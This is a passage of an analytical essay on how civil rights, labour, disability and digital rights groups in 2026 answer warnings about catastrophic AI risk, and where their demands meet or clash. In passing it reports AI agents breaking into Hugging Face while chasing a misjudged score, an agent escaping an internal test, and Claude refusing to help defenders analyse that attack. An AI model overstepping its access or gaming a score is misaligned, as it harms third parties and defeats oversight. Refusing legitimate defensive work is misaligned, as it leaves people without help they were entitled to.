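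A weaker form of the argument still holds. A company can employ people who sincerely fear extinction and also benefit when the public hears them. Gebru describes executives who have held these fears for years, and Duran, her interviewer, thinks they see themselves as heroes in a cosmic final struggle. Both accounts are consistent with the executives being sincere. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger takes a similar view in *AI Could Be Dangerous*. He does not think anyone staged the episode, but he finds it convenient that rival executives agreed on their preferred solution so soon after a "jolt of public fear". He also thinks years of frightening talk have harmed the industry by feeding public opposition to data centres.

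Coxon's resignation therefore counts against the claim that nobody in the industry believes the warnings, but not against the claim that the industry uses them. Neither the resignation nor a bad motive for the warnings would show whether they are true. To argue that they are false, Gebru relies on a separate claim, that companies are selling unreliable products as superintelligent ones.

Her description of the products fits the Hugging Face break-in better than her critics might expect. The agents were acting on a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score them, and the test itself contained mistakes. These faults did not make the system harmless, since it still broke into another company. California's suit over the break-in relies on older laws, which is the remedy she prefers.

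Other scholars share her suspicion. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) treated Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on "The Existential Threat of AI", which included a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as another step in his "descent into doomerism". In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations That Suit*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer (2026) objects to letting companies "launder responsibility" for tools they made. Ringer's worry is reasonable, because stories about machines acting on their own can make it seem that no person is to blame. California has dealt with part of the problem by barring defendants from arguing in court that the AI acted on its own.

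Gebru has since also criticised treating AI mainly as a national security issue, telling CNN that this does not help society, according to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. She argues that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry between states draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and concentrated power, and can take decisions about AI out of public debate. The recent history of the British and American safety institutes supports her argument, because both governments kept the security work and dropped the work on bias.

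### "Black Chicago cannot wait"

An October 2026 editorial in the Chicago Crusader, a Black newspaper, takes almost the opposite view of the warnings. The editors report Coxon's resignation and the proposal by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence, and comment, "They are right." But they add that Black Chicago "cannot wait on the end of the world", because AI is already in "our medicine, our mortgages and our mug shots".

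Most of the editorial is a list of cases. Some involve face recognition, which led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams in front of his daughters, and Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant. Others involve ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to possible gunfire. Michael Williams, a 65-year-old Chicagoan, spent nearly a year in jail because of an alert that the software had classified as a firecracker and an employee then relabelled as a gunshot. The city paid him $500,000 in March. The editorial also cites SafeRent, which paid $2.3 million over tenant-screening scores that penalised people with housing vouchers.

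The evidence on this list varies in strength. The court cases are well documented. The city's inspector general found that about 9% of ShotSpotter alerts led to evidence of a gun crime, a poor rate for a system that sends armed officers into neighbourhoods, though some of the other alerts may have been real shots that left no trace. The Markup, a news site, found that lenders turned down Black applicants 80% more often than comparable white ones, but it had no credit scores, which lenders said might account for some of the gap.

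The editors' best-known complaint is about Illinois's new law on frontier AI. Its independent audits do not start until 2028, and the editors write that these will ask only whether the machines might end the world, "Not whether they are ending us." This exaggerates the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is far short of the end of the world, but the editors are right that the audits cover only catastrophic risk.

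The groups want the audits to start now and to cover lenders and police forces, with fines large enough for a billionaire to feel. Covering lenders and police forces would need a separate law, and the groups are asking for the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act.

### What the AI Civil Rights Act would do

Senator Ed Markey introduced the bill in 2024. He reintroduced it on 2 December 2025 with Representatives Yvette Clarke, Pramila Jayapal, Summer Lee and Ayanna Pressley, in partnership with the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025), a legal advocacy group. All five sponsors are Democrats.

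The 2024 version would apply to algorithms that help make important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, credit, health care and criminal justice. Companies could not sell or use one that discriminates, including through *disparate impact*, where a practice puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage, even unintentionally. Developers would have to evaluate an algorithm before releasing it, and the companies using it would have to assess its effects each year. If harm was plausible, an independent auditor would have to examine it in full. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and individuals could enforce the law.

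Discrimination by software is usually unintended. Federal agencies now give such cases low priority, so the right to sue also matters, because it would let rejected applicants act without an agency's help.

The bill would cover the hypothetical lender whose model wrongly rejected 200,000 people, if the rejections fell more heavily on one group. It would do little about a chatbot that encourages suicide, since the chatbot isn't deciding who gets a job or a loan, and nothing about an agent that escapes from a laboratory. The Crusader's editors seem to understand this, since they support both the bill and the ban on superintelligence.

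Other groups concentrate on part of the work instead of supporting all of it. Miranda Bogen directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Asked in the autumn about AI systems that improve themselves, she said her organisation had not focused on that threat because it was thinking about people's experiences with technology already in their lives, according to Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*. She did not dismiss the danger, and said that with both self-improving AI and existing technology, companies decide to go ahead "very, very quickly", with too little time to ask whether they should. She wants to change the incentives that make them hurry.

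### Distrusting the people who give the warning

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigning against AI in surveillance and warfare, responded to the alarm within days. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, says "We can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself", but she believes AI executives when they say their technology is dangerous. She wants strict regulation that holds companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevents future harm, and she wants lawmakers to take advice from independent experts and the communities most affected. She considers unregulated AI an existential threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself".

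Greer also says that nobody can really trust anything these executives say, so it's fair to ask why she believes their warnings. People often give more weight to an admission that hurts the person making it, but that applies here only if the warnings hurt the companies, which Gebru disputes. Greer's position is easier to defend if it rests on evidence from outsiders. METR's investigators, who don't work for OpenAI, read the July agents' messages themselves, although OpenAI controlled their access.

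Public Citizen, the consumer group, argues for AI rules without assuming that the companies' warnings are true. In August 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter about a "limited window" to defend hospitals and water plants against AI-driven cyberattacks. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and give local institutions access to defensive AI through trusted providers. JB Branch, who directs the group's work on federal AI policy, replied that a threat serious enough to demand urgent action is also "serious enough to demand binding rules", according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. On this argument, the companies should accept rules if they are right about the danger, and the public should not pay them to deal with it if they are wrong.

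This is a good test of sincerity, but it can't settle whether to fund the hospitals. A hospital that needs protection from hackers needs it even if the seller is a hypocrite, and the government can attach conditions to the money.

Public Citizen's distrust of the companies later led it to join the suit to freeze frontier AI, a drastic remedy, whereas Gebru's distrust has led her to doubt the catastrophic risks.

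### Existential for whom

Some advocates have tried to change what counts as an existential risk. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made the best-known argument of this kind in a speech in London on 1 November 2023, the day the first AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park. She said that governments had to deal with threats to individuals and communities as well as threats to humanity as a whole. She described an older man who loses his health care plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased face recognition.

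Harris used "existential" in a different sense from Musk, whose reply to Gebru applied it only to events that kill everybody. Moving between the two senses can mislead. A man who loses his health plan may die, but he may also win an appeal, and society can still change the algorithm. Neither remedy is possible after extinction. Calling both harms existential does not help a government decide how much to spend on preventing each.

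She still has a fair point about why catastrophe is bad. If only living people count, an event that kills 8 billion is terrible because of what it does to each of them, and a person killed by a faulty algorithm loses just as much. Anyone who cares about the catastrophe for that reason has the same reason to care about the death caused by the algorithm.

Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, drew a practical lesson from a similar idea at a civil rights conference in May 2026. She said that many communities had "already lived through various forms of apocalypse" and that other people could learn from them (Hendrix 2026, *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*). Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, but many people have lived through the collapse of the institutions around them. If accumulative risk is real, their knowledge of how to keep a community going when services fail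 is relevant evidence. It would help less with a sudden pandemic or an AI agent that nobody can switch off.

Some campaigners already treat the two agendas as one. Wynd Kaufmyn, an engineer and activist, is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. Speaking to Democracy Now! from a San Francisco jail, she listed surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and mass shootings among the reasons to stop it, along with the risk to all of humanity.

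### Civil rights coalitions

In a July letter to a commission of House Democrats, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, asked for mandatory bias testing, privacy protections, strong enforcement, a federal law that establishes liability for disparate impact, and help for workers and communities that AI disrupts. It also opposed any language that would override state laws. These demands do not depend on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and meeting them would not hinder efforts to prevent one.

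In *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026), the Center for Civil Rights and Technology responded to several technology bills in August, calling them a missed opportunity and asking for enforceable federal AI legislation that protects people from discrimination.

In September, the month of Coxon's resignation, the centre published *Our Tech, Our Future* (2026), a collection of seven essays by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues on hiring, disability, the siting of data centres, surveillance by immigration authorities, the rights of Latinos, state law and elections. None of the titles refers to extinction or loss of control. The writers probably finished before the alarm began, so the titles are better evidence of what they work on than of what they think of the alarm.

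In the essay on hiring, Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, complains that discussions of AI are almost exclusively about profits and "the race for global AI dominance". This is also a distraction argument, but she blames commercial and national competition, rather than fear of catastrophe, for pushing workers' rights aside. Many people in AI safety complain about the same race. Burrows wants workers to have a say in which tools their employers adopt, and employers to test a tool on their own data before they rely on it.

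Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who runs the centre, has come closest to answering the catastrophe question directly. On stage with Benjamin in May, she described a "middle ground" between stories of AI as a saviour and as a dystopia. She said guardrails now would keep society from ever reaching the awful scenarios people predict for 5, 10 or 50 years ahead. That is plausible for a slow erosion of rights but less convincing for loss of control, because bias tests and privacy rules for today's products would not stop an AI agent from escaping an internal test.

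### Disability organisations

Most of these documents mention disabled people, usually in a list with other groups. Burrows is more specific, warning that wearable AI devices could collect information that reveals a worker's disability, which might violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. She also asks employers to check that hiring tools are accessible.

Disability groups' own statements on AI have mainly concerned laws and products. Some signed the letter against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Maria Town, who heads the American Association of People with Disabilities, wrote the essay on disability in *Our Tech, Our Future*. Its title, "Access and Independence, But at What Cost?", reflects AI's potential to help as well as harm. Software that describes images to blind people or captions speech for deaf people is useful every day. A long freeze on new models could delay improvements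 to it, so disabled people could lose out from a precaution that would affect many others very little.

Disabled people also have a particular stake in preventing disasters such as long blackouts, so a disability organisation could reasonably have a position on catastrophic AI risk. A small organisation with a legal caseload has to choose its subjects, so its silence would not mean that it had rejected the idea.

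### Unions

The two agendas have come closest on labour. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, held a meeting in New Orleans that produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors and caregivers and then in most jobs and decisions, with power ending up in unaccountable institutions and their machines. Supporters also want to ban legal personhood for AI, require labels on AI-generated content and make executives criminally liable for products that cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

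The phrase "race to replace" is important to this alliance because it describes an employer replacing a cashier and a government handing its decisions to machines as one process. A union can therefore sign without deciding how likely extinction is, because a slower race would give its members more time in either case.

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* displays the logos of 42 organisations. They include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, as well as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The site also shows the logos of ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign against extinction risk, and of Heat Initiative and Public Citizen. None of the 42 is a disability organisation, and the Leadership Conference is not among them.

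Some groups that work on catastrophic risk have also backed labour and civil rights groups. In spring 2026, 40 organisations sent a letter to Congress about workers' rights and discrimination, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The institute led the effort with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups. The youth-led group Encode and the Leadership Conference were among the original signatories, and the Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America signed later.

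In September the Future of Life Institute held an assembly in Washington. The scheduled speakers included the presidents of the AFL-CIO and the teachers' union, along with Sanders, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator was running, and for a complete ban on superintelligence.

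It isn't clear how far union members share the fear behind the declaration. They have a simpler reason to support slowing AI, which is to protect jobs. The evidence on whether AI reduces employment is disputed. The Townhall columnist cites a study of 22,000 companies in which the heaviest users of AI increased white-collar employment by 10.2%. But growing companies can afford more software, so the study doesn't show that AI created the jobs. If AI turned out to add jobs, some unions might lose interest in slowing it down.

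### Who speaks for whom

The Crusader's editors write "our faces" and "our wages" as if they spoke for all of Black Chicago, though they weren't elected to do so. Readers can argue with an editorial or stop buying the paper. Gebru speaks for herself, and her authority comes from her research. Fight for the Future depends on donors and supporters, who can leave but don't usually vote on its statements.

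Unions have a better claim to represent people, because members pay dues and elect their leaders, but it matters which union body signed. The Economic Policy Institute lists both the AFL-CIO and its technology institute as signatories of the letter to Congress. Only the technology institute's logo appears on the declaration. That may just reflect who attended the meeting, but it is a weaker commitment from the AFL-CIO, a federation of dozens of unions with different interests. A union whose members build data centres, for example, would view a halt to new ones differently.

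The Leadership Conference is a coalition of organisations, including the Service Employees International Union, UnidosUS and the Sikh Coalition. It commissioned a survey of 1,000 adults, *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for Policies Preventing AI Discrimination and Bias* (2026), with extra samples of 100 each of Black, Latino, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and Indigenous adults. The margin of error is 3.1 percentage points overall and about 10 for a group of 100, so the poll can show that a large majority of a group wants protection, but not whether one group wants it slightly more than another.

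People in poorer countries are the hardest to represent in this debate. Three interviews on the podcast Computer Says Maybe suggest what a wider discussion might include. Gebru talked about frugal AI, Chinasa Okolo about cooperation between many countries, and Nikhil Dey about accountability. Dey helped found MKSS, a workers' organisation in Rajasthan that campaigned for India's right-to-information law. Its members read official spending records aloud at village hearings so that residents could identify roads that had never been built and wages that had never arrived. Residents need the records for this kind of audit, but no technical training. They could check an automated benefits system in the same way, but not whether a laboratory was at risk of losing control of its AI.

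One activist from Rajasthan cannot speak for most of the world's population, and neither can the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, who briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI on 23 September. People in poorer countries would be as exposed as anyone to a global catastrophe and have less money to recover from one, but they have almost no control over the companies that might cause it.

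### Where the demands meet

The firmest common demand is that Congress not override state AI laws. The Leadership Conference has opposed such an override since at least September 2025, when its Center for Civil Rights and Technology (2025) wrote to a House subcommittee about the issue. After Trump's executive order that December, the coalition's president, Maya Wiley, said in a statement published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law that "we can never support a ban on local protections" while there are no federal safeguards. Safety campaigners also oppose an override because they want to keep state laws on frontier AI.

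Both also want companies to be liable for harm, but they mean different kinds of liability. Disparate impact liability doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. The criminal liability in the declaration would require much stronger proof, usually including proof of what an executive knew. Disparate impact liability would be far more useful to a civil rights lawyer, because there is rarely written evidence that a company intended its software to discriminate. Criminal liability is better suited to cases where an executive released a dangerous system despite warnings from staff.

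Independent audits have the widest support. The Crusader's editors want more of them, the AI Civil Rights Act would require them, and Public Citizen wants independent oversight. But auditing lenders and auditing frontier laboratories are separate jobs, and if legislators funded only one, these allies would compete for the money.

### Where they clash

The two agendas conflict most clearly over open models. Greer wants rules that deal with harm "without undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players". Many people who worry about catastrophe want to restrict the open release of the most powerful models, because a developer can't recall a model or repair its safeguards once anyone can download it. According to Townhall, when Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's Claude to analyse the July attack, Claude refused because of its safety rules, and the defenders turned to a Chinese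 model. Restricting open models might therefore stop defenders as well as attackers. Enforcing the restrictions would probably also require monitoring who runs which models, and Fight for the Future spends much of its time campaigning against surveillance.

These groups also disagree about a pause. The Crusader's editors support a ban on superintelligence, while Bender and Hanna think Sanders has lost his way. The editors are impatient with measures that leave existing systems alone, such as an order by Chicago's mayor asking the city council to halt new data centres. "It halts nothing else," they write, and all 39 existing centres will keep running. A freeze on frontier models would likewise leave existing systems running.

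The alliance has not yet faced its hardest test, a bill in Congress that would divide its members. Such a bill could create strong federal oversight of frontier models but, to win passage, cancel state laws on hiring software and automated decisions. Civil rights groups would have strong reason to oppose it, while someone who believes there is a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years would have strong reason to accept it. Congress could also do the reverse and pass a civil rights bill that overrode state laws on frontier models. Either bill would force groups that signed each other's letters in 2026 to decide whether they support each other's aims or only share an opposition to preemption.
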